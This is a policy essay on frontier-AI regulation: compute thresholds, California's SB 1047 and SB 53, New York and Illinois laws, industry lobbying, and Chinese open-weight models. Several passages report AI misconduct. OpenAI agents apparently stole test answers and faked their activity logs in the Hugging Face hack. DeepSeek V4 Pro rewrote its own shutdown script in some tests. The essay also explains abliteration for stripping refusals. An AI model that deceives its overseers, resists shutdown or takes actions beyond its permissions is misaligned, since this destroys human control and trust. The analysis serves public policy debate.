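An alternative is to measure capability directly. The US government now does this for one kind of danger, with a classified assessment of cyber skills. A capability test would cover DeepSeek-V3 if it scored well, however little compute it used. But the regulator has to wait for a finished model and keep finding harder tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) noted in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months. They built a statistical scale that ranks models and benchmarks together, so researchers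 can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. A legislature could set a threshold on a scale like this and keep it when individual tests became too easy, though someone would have to maintain the scale and companies would argue about which tests to include.

Loss is a possible compromise, because a developer can measure it during pre-training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and wait to cross each limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. He welcomed the idea but warned that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Loss shares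 this weakness with raw compute, though it does reflect improvements in algorithms and data that raw compute misses.

Another option is "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the algorithm. If DeepSeek-V3's methods were ten times as efficient as those of some reference year, its effective compute would be 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU's threshold. Heim and Koessler considered effective compute a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure, since a regulator would need to know how efficient each company's secret methods were.

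Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a larger change in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The law would regulate companies instead of models, and would cover a company based on a trigger such as its annual spending on AI research and development. The rules would then apply to everything the company does with advanced AI, including how it secures its computers and what it does with models it never releases. The company would not need to check whether it was covered each time it built a model, and a more efficient algorithm would not exempt it unless its spending also fell.

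This approach suits the large American developers, whose spending is enormous. It would do less about a small company that used distillation to build a dangerous model. It would also cover companies that spend heavily on AI but don't build frontier models, such as a carmaker working on self-driving, unless the law defined the relevant spending narrowly. A developer could spread its work across several subsidiaries, so the law would have to add their spending together.

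Legislators can also combine tests, covering either models that meet any one of them or only models that meet them all. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, tried both approaches. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute, so it would have included newer models that reached the same performance with less compute. The final version covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, so some models would have fallen outside it as computing got cheaper.

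| Test | Who could escape | Who might be covered by mistake | When it can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers with efficient algorithms or distilled models | Developers of large but harmless models | Before training |
| Capability | Developers who tune a model to score badly | Developers whose models have seen the test questions | After training |
| Company size or spending | Small companies with dangerous models; groups that split their spending | Big spenders on other kinds of AI | Before any particular model exists |
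| Compute **or** capability | Developers who stay under the compute line and hide what the model can do | Anyone that either test covers wrongly | Partly before training, partly after |
| Compute **and** size | Small companies, and large ones with efficient models | Large companies with big but harmless models | Before training |

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine, then use tests of those models to decide what the developers must do. They wanted crude measures to trigger only light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, with any early precautions lifted if the tests found no danger. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before they begin a full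 risk assessment.

Heim and Koessler thought Hooker had raised real problems but had misjudged what the thresholds were for. The 2023 US executive order used its threshold only to require reports. The EU's heavier duties are closer to what Hooker feared, though providers can contest a model's classification.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar defence. It argues that if a registration rule covers a harmless model, the company only does some unnecessary paperwork, while registration lets the government see much more of what developers are building. The paper accepts that rules restricting how companies may deploy models would need more careful criteria, but argues that compute and cost may be the only workable criteria until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

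Using compute only as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds cover harmless models, but a poor answer to the complaint that they miss dangerous ones, because models below the threshold never undergo the later tests. The threshold therefore has to be low enough to catch nearly everything of concern, and 10²⁶ operations no longer looks low enough.

Anthropic's McCandlish said the company had supported SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point and had since June 2026 recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected on 30 November that a 10²⁵ threshold would burden smaller developers and help richer ones. According to EconoTimes'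 *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the threshold was about one-hundredth of the compute used to train leading frontier models.

Sacks's figure of 10²⁷ may be right for the very largest models, but it is a poor guide to the rest of the frontier if most of this year's Claude models used less than a tenth of that. His concern about small developers is more serious, because a run of 10²⁵ operations cost only about $7 million in 2024, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But the 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, most of them very large companies. The proposal that McCandlish described is for large developers, so whether it would hurt start-ups depends mainly on how the law defines "large".

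DeepSeek-V3 would still be below the lower threshold. To cover such a model by compute alone, a regulator would need a threshold of about 3 × 10²⁴, which would also cover many more models that nobody has reason to worry about. The EU avoids this by letting the Commission designate a capable model whatever its compute, but the Commission has to find the model first, and by then its developer may already have released the weights.

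## State laws that define frontier models, 2024 to 2026

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly want them to trigger light duties, but California's first frontier bill, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), used one to trigger heavy ones. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed the milder SB 53, and New York and Illinois have since adopted its definitions. Leading AI companies took positions on all of these bills, and those positions can be used to test the prediction that large developers would seek frontier rules for their own advantage.

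### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version defined "covered models" as those that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill also applied to modified versions if another company had spent at least $10 million on them.

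Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol that included protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harms", such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, describes these duties and several others. An outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance, and a state Board of Frontier Models could have updated the definition by regulation.

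Under SB 1047, if a model caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. The bill came closer than any later state law to the licensing that critics had feared in 2023, although the developer, not a regulator, would have decided whether a model was safe enough to release.

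In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected to using cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He warned that this could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring how people used a model, so a large system would face strict standards even for basic tasks. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

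Newsom's two objections to SB 1047 require different laws. If small, specialised models are dangerous, the state needs a better definition of the models it regulates. If the danger depends on how a model is used, the state needs rules for hospitals, banks and others that use AI. SB 53, which Newsom signed, provides neither. It has the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and adds a test of company revenue, so it relies on size at least as much as the bill he vetoed.

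SB 53's lighter duties make a crude threshold easier to accept, since SB 1047 could have delayed the release of a harmless model. But that is an objection to SB 1047's duties, and Newsom put much of the blame on its threshold in his veto message.

### From the California report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group to study how to regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies would disclose how they managed risks and others could check those disclosures. The group compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which had known that smoking caused cancer and concealed it.

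The working group advised against relying on any single threshold, and wanted policymakers to be able to change both the threshold values and the metrics used. It also cautioned against the usual tests of company size because small developers could build risky models, and gave DeepSeek as an example.

Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025 to follow the report. Over the summer the bill lost much of the "verify" part. The Assembly committee lists the main cuts, which it says legislators made "to address opposition concerns":

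| | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue that triggers the heaviest duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can change the definitions | The attorney general | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |
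| Risk assessments for internal use | Subject to public disclosure | Confidential summaries sent to the state |

### What SB 53 requires

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a foundation model on which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations, so the law can apply before the model is finished. The $500 million revenue test for a "large frontier developer" covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue would be in the lower tier.

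Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
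- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition is narrow. A thousand separate frauds costing $2 million each would not count, because no single incident reaches $1 billion. A $2 billion cyberattack would probably not count either if a human hacker directed the model at every step. A fall in share prices never counts as property damage.

Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. This makes the kind of promise that companies made at Seoul a legal duty, but the law sets no standard for what the framework has to achieve, so each company still decides what to promise. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

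Every frontier developer must publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, with each new frontier model. A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. It must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risks from its internal use of its models, every three months unless it proposes another reasonable schedule.

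The whistleblower rules in SB 53 bar frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. They protect only employees whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who reported a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the rules are broader than the rest of the law in that they cover dangers from any of the company's foundation models, including those below the compute threshold.

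Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek fines, and only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul asked for changes to scale it back after the technology industry lobbied against it, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025). She signed the original text in December on condition that legislators amend it. She said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026.

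Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as signed | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Similar compute threshold plus $100 million in compute costs; also distilled models | Same as California | Same as California |
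| Test for the heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Spending on compute | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
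| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Replaced in March 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027 |

New York's amendments brought its law closer to California's but removed a useful provision, which, as Maldonado notes, covered models distilled from larger ones. The amended law covers a distilled model only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations. New York kept its shorter deadline for incident reports, and its financial regulator can write further rules, whereas only the legislature can change California's definitions.

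The Illinois audit partly restores what California had cut. The auditor will check whether a company complies with the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. The audit still goes further than California's law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) found that the California law had no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

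### The first year of SB 53

The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 was the first serious test of SB 53. Mission Local reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, apparently to steal the answers to an internal cybersecurity test. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. One involves tampering with or stealing a model's weights, and another involves losing control of a model; both require death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported any of these harms from the hack.

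The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This is a closer fit, because the agents faked parts of their activity logs. But the deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A lawyer could argue that the exception for tests did not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not deception. The catastrophic risk requirement would be harder to meet.

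Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed the compute threshold for leaving the incident unregulated. But a lower threshold would not have been enough, because the first three categories would still have required much worse harm. One of the 2025 cuts had limited some kinds of incident to those that caused harm. The earlier wording may not have covered this hack either, but the cut made SB 53 less useful for learning from near misses.

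In their November 2026 study for Carnegie, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe California's SB 53 as a way for legislators to learn about the risks through mandatory disclosure before deciding on stricter rules. Legislators may otherwise entrench bad rules by acting too early or leave the public exposed by waiting. They call the law a "critical first step", but conclude that California needs to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents and to strengthen its system for evaluating models. They also want the state to prepare for AI that automates AI research.

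The study is mainly meant to guide officials implementing SB 53, and many of the choices it discusses, such as how detailed frameworks should be, are still open. It is too early to know how well companies have complied. The state's first summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

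Outsiders still learned a good deal about the Hugging Face hack because OpenAI disclosed its role and let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate. But OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, even though it had noticed irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An auditor with legal powers might not have had to accept those terms.

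In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). SB 1047, proposed two years earlier, would have required audits and the ability to shut models down.

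### What the lobbying record shows

OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed SB 1047, even though its demanding requirements gave large developers their best chance, if they wanted one, to shut out competitors with frontier rules. Eight members of Congress from California also wrote to Newsom, calling the dangers "hypothetical". Anthropic asked for changes, and after Wiener made many of them, it told Newsom in an August 2024 letter that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

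The companies did not welcome SB 1047, the closest thing to a licence on offer, and this counts against the theory. It doesn't rule the theory out, because a company could oppose SB 1047 and still want a federal licence.

They also divided over SB 53. Anthropic supported it, along with unions, children's advocates and AI safety groups. Anthropic told legislators in a letter that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and would stop competition from pushing companies to disclose less. Anthropic may have hoped to hold less careful rivals to its own standard, though mostly large ones, because the bill spared small companies the heaviest duties. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it.

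The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. They argued that it should also cover risky models from small developers, citing DeepSeek and the California report. They also asked for lighter penalties, more flexible deadlines and at least 60 days to correct violations. The first request alone would fit critics' prediction that big companies would try to extend a burden to small ones, but companies that wanted to use the law against their competitors would have had little reason to make it easier to comply with.

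After lobbying, New York cut the maximum fines by 90% and removed the rule on distilled models. OpenAI later backed the New York and Illinois laws. It calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. Uniform rules are convenient for a company that operates everywhere, and a mild law that several states copy could make a stricter one harder to pass. But Illinois added audits to the shared rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported its bill while trade groups criticised it, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*.

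The industry also split over which political campaigns to fund, with people at OpenAI on both sides. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in November 2025 that it would oppose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Wiener, who also ran for Congress, received hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

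Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so its opposition to frontier laws fits the theory that such laws favour established companies. Brockman's opposition doesn't fit that theory, because OpenAI is one of the companies the laws would supposedly protect.

Through 2025, the record fits capture by dilution much better than capture by licensing. No state created a licence, and most of the documented pressure from industry was for weaker rules. A California legislative committee recorded that the cuts to the state's bill addressed opponents' concerns. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture also requires harm to the public interest, which is harder to establish. California dropped its audit requirement, and its narrow reporting duty did not cover the Hugging Face hack. But Newsom had already vetoed one strict bill, and Wiener might have got no law if he had refused to compromise.

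The events of 2026 fit neither theory well. OpenAI and Anthropic backed an Illinois audit requirement that will apply to them, and OpenAI asked California for stricter rules after its models caused an embarrassing incident. Both moves may be partly public relations. Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, but the Illinois requirement gives the two companies no direct advantage over start-ups because it covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

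## Open-weight and Chinese models at the frontier

The laws in California, New York and Illinois work best if a few companies build the most capable models and keep the weights private. Outsiders can then test a model before its release, and its developer can add filters, cut off customers or withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. The frontier roughly fit this description in 2023, when nearly all of those companies were American. By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and only months behind the best closed ones.

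### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), the company acknowledged in a policy of 3 December that it has less control over a model once the weights are public, and that the safeguards on its own servers don't come with the download. A filter that checks each request, for example, protects only DeepSeek's own service.

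A downloaded model keeps its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, but users can remove it. In one method, called abliteration, a user compares the model's internal activity when it refuses with its activity when it answers, finds the pattern associated with refusal, and edits the weights to suppress that pattern.

It is also unclear who should be held responsible for later misuse. One company may publish a model, a second may fine-tune it, and a third may host the new version and rent it to a criminal. The original developer can't see the criminal's requests, and the host may not know what the model can do.

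Some control remains if the model is very large. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where takedown requests have a better chance of working. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a leading Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, far more than a home computer has. But a criminal can rent chips in a country that ignores takedown requests, or distil the model into a smaller one.

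### Marginal risk and the 2024 debate

None of this shows that publishing weights does much harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that people should judge an open model by its "marginal risk", or how much it increases the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older tools such as web search. If a search engine explains how to make a poison as well as the model does, the marginal risk is close to zero.

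*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' framework. An analyst specifies the threat, then works out how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then gives evidence of the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse and found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several. They thought the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws, because of experience with earlier technology, but expected the risks to change as models and defences improved.

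The American government reached a similar view. President Biden's 2023 order had asked for advice on open weights, and NTIA responded with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, or promoting them. It recommended monitoring and advised against restrictions for the time being. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's admission that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult".

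That uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, and that developers could get many of the benefits of open release in other ways, such as giving researchers special access. If a company holds back a harmless model for six months, people lose six months of its benefits, but the company can't undo the open release of a dangerous one.

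The baseline for measuring marginal risk also shifts with each release. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* warned of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which each release adds only a little risk but the total becomes unacceptable. If ten successive open models each made a serious attack 5% more likely than it was before, the attack would end up 63% more likely, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model changed little. The report therefore advised companies and regulators to set a tolerable level of risk before measuring marginal risk against it.

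In 2024 the evidence favored Kapoor and colleagues in this argument, because nobody had shown an open model causing anything close to a catastrophe. But that evidence covered only the open models available at the time, so it could not settle what to do about those of 2026.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its successors

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had come out in full the month before. DeepSeek published the weights under a licence that let anyone use and modify them, along with a paper explaining the method. It had built R1 on V3, a model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power set as California's threshold. A week after R1 came out, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day, and President Trump called the release a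 "wake-up call" for American industry.

Before R1, the best-known open-weight models had come from Meta, an American company that US lawmakers could regulate. After R1, lawmakers had to consider that a rule might delay an American model while a similar Chinese one was free to download.

Several Chinese companies have since taken the lead in turn. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. DeepSeek's V4 Pro overtook it by April 2026, followed in June by GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and in July by Moonshot's Kimi K3. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reported that K3 ranked third in the world on one independent index, at a third of the price of Anthropic's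 Claude Fable 5, and that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year. Because several companies supply these models, persuading one of them to stop would not end the supply.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. But EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

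### How far behind?

The most useful measure of how far a model trails the frontier is the time since a leading model first performed as well. Epoch AI calculates this lag from an index that combines many benchmarks. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up slightly from the three months Epoch AI had reported the previous October. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

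UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 465* that the lag was somewhat longer in simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack. CAISI has made its own estimates.

| Who measured it | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
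| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, cyber only | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |

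These figures measure slightly different things. Some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed, so Epoch AI's two averages don't conflict. All of the estimates start from the release of the American model, so if a company has already used a stronger model internally for months, the gap between what exists and what anyone can download is longer than they suggest.

Percentage gaps are less informative than gaps measured in time, because the leading models all score close to 100% on some tests, which makes a gap look small however long it took to close. Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford's AI Index that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%.

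### The American government's tests

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields. It treated the models like students taking an exam, and estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is then:

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

CAISI converted the models' abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. The 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it should solve 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

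DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
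| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro may be better at exam questions than at long practical tasks. It did much worse on the two tests that were not public, which might suggest that it had seen the answers to public tests during training. But that would not explain the largest gap, which is on the hacking challenges, because those are public. A single figure of eight months does not show that the model is level in mathematics and much further behind in hacking, the skill that worries governments most.

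CAISI's results warrant some caution. Part of its job is to help secure American leadership in AI, so it has an interest in finding a large gap, and outsiders can't rerun its private tests. It also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a sample of the challenges. But it chose the benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions. The British institute also found a gap of several months, using its own tests.

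CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to help develop a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. This comparison needs care because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai might use, but tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on. That is unfair to Z.ai if a business is choosing between two online services, but it is the right way to assess the risk from criminals, who would download the weights and run them without filters.

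The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together shortly before Moonshot published its weights. K3 did much worse than the best American models, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In tests on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

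But K3 did complete The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to take over. It succeeded once in ten attempts, while the best closed models were by then succeeding six or seven times. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the assessment as evidence that the United States still led. The assessment also showed that an open-weight model could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself about three months after AISI reported the first success by any model.

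Moonshot seems to have taken the problem seriously. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), citing the company's announcement, reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before releasing it. This should be harder to undo than a trained refusal, because a user would have to restore the skill, not just unlock it. Still, someone with enough examples of exploits could try to retrain the model to write them.

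### How Chinese institutions use the term

China accepted a description of frontier AI at Bletchley, but its binding rules don't depend on that description. Its generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public, regardless of how advanced the model is. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, is broader and not binding. The revised version discusses weapons and loss of human control, and suggests grading risks by how people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.

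The term "frontier AI" is more common among researchers and companies. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It has "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) applied it to seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. None of the tested models had crossed a red line, though several had crossed yellow lines for some dangers.

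In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and be more open about those models. Unlike the companies that made commitments at the Seoul summit, they did not promise to set thresholds at which they would stop developing or deploying a model.

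Chinese AI companies have published few safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published results for 31 of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only nine of those 31 had results by launch. The companies may have done other tests privately, and the total probably includes many minor models that didn't need testing for catastrophic risks. But CAISI found that Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, had not published any results on safeguards for GLM-5.2.

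Under its December policy, DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones on four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, manipulation and loss of control. It tests models without its server-side filters before publishing their weights.

| Tier | How the model compares in that area | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
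| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | After the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but behind the closed frontier | After further analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or beyond the closed frontier | Only with committee approval and a documented margin of safety below the red lines |

This combines the relative sense of "frontier" with marginal risk, and it has the weakness that the *International AI Safety Report* described. If Moonshot publishes a model with dangerous hacking skills, the standard for L1 rises, and a slightly weaker DeepSeek model then needs only the ordinary assessment. The red lines could prevent this because they don't move when a rival releases a model. DeepSeek refers to the red lines in the second version of the Shanghai framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't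 Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), but its own staff decide whether a model has crossed one. Concordia AI, which assessed V4 Pro at DeepSeek's request, found that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without filters and in 12% with them.

### China as an argument for lighter and stricter rules

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules would help China catch up. Anthropic also cited China that month, but it asked for tighter chip export controls and for government testing of models. In California, trade groups cited DeepSeek to argue that SB 53 should cover small developers too.

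The argument for lighter rules depends on how much rules slow American companies down, and so far there is little sign that they do. Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the average lag of open-weight models has been a month longer than the figure Epoch AI reported before the law. That difference is too small to attribute to the law, but it does not support the claim that state rules are making the United States lose its lead. Rules that require licences or long delays before release could slow companies more.

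Members of Congress now cite this competition when they call for intervention. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November compared Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, which American phone companies bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid to remove. The report found that Chinese models were already widely used in the American economy and that much of their apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models. It recommended, among other things, penalizing that extraction and building an American alternative. An American open-weight model would make businesses less dependent on China, but its developer, like a Chinese one, couldn't recall copies that others had downloaded.

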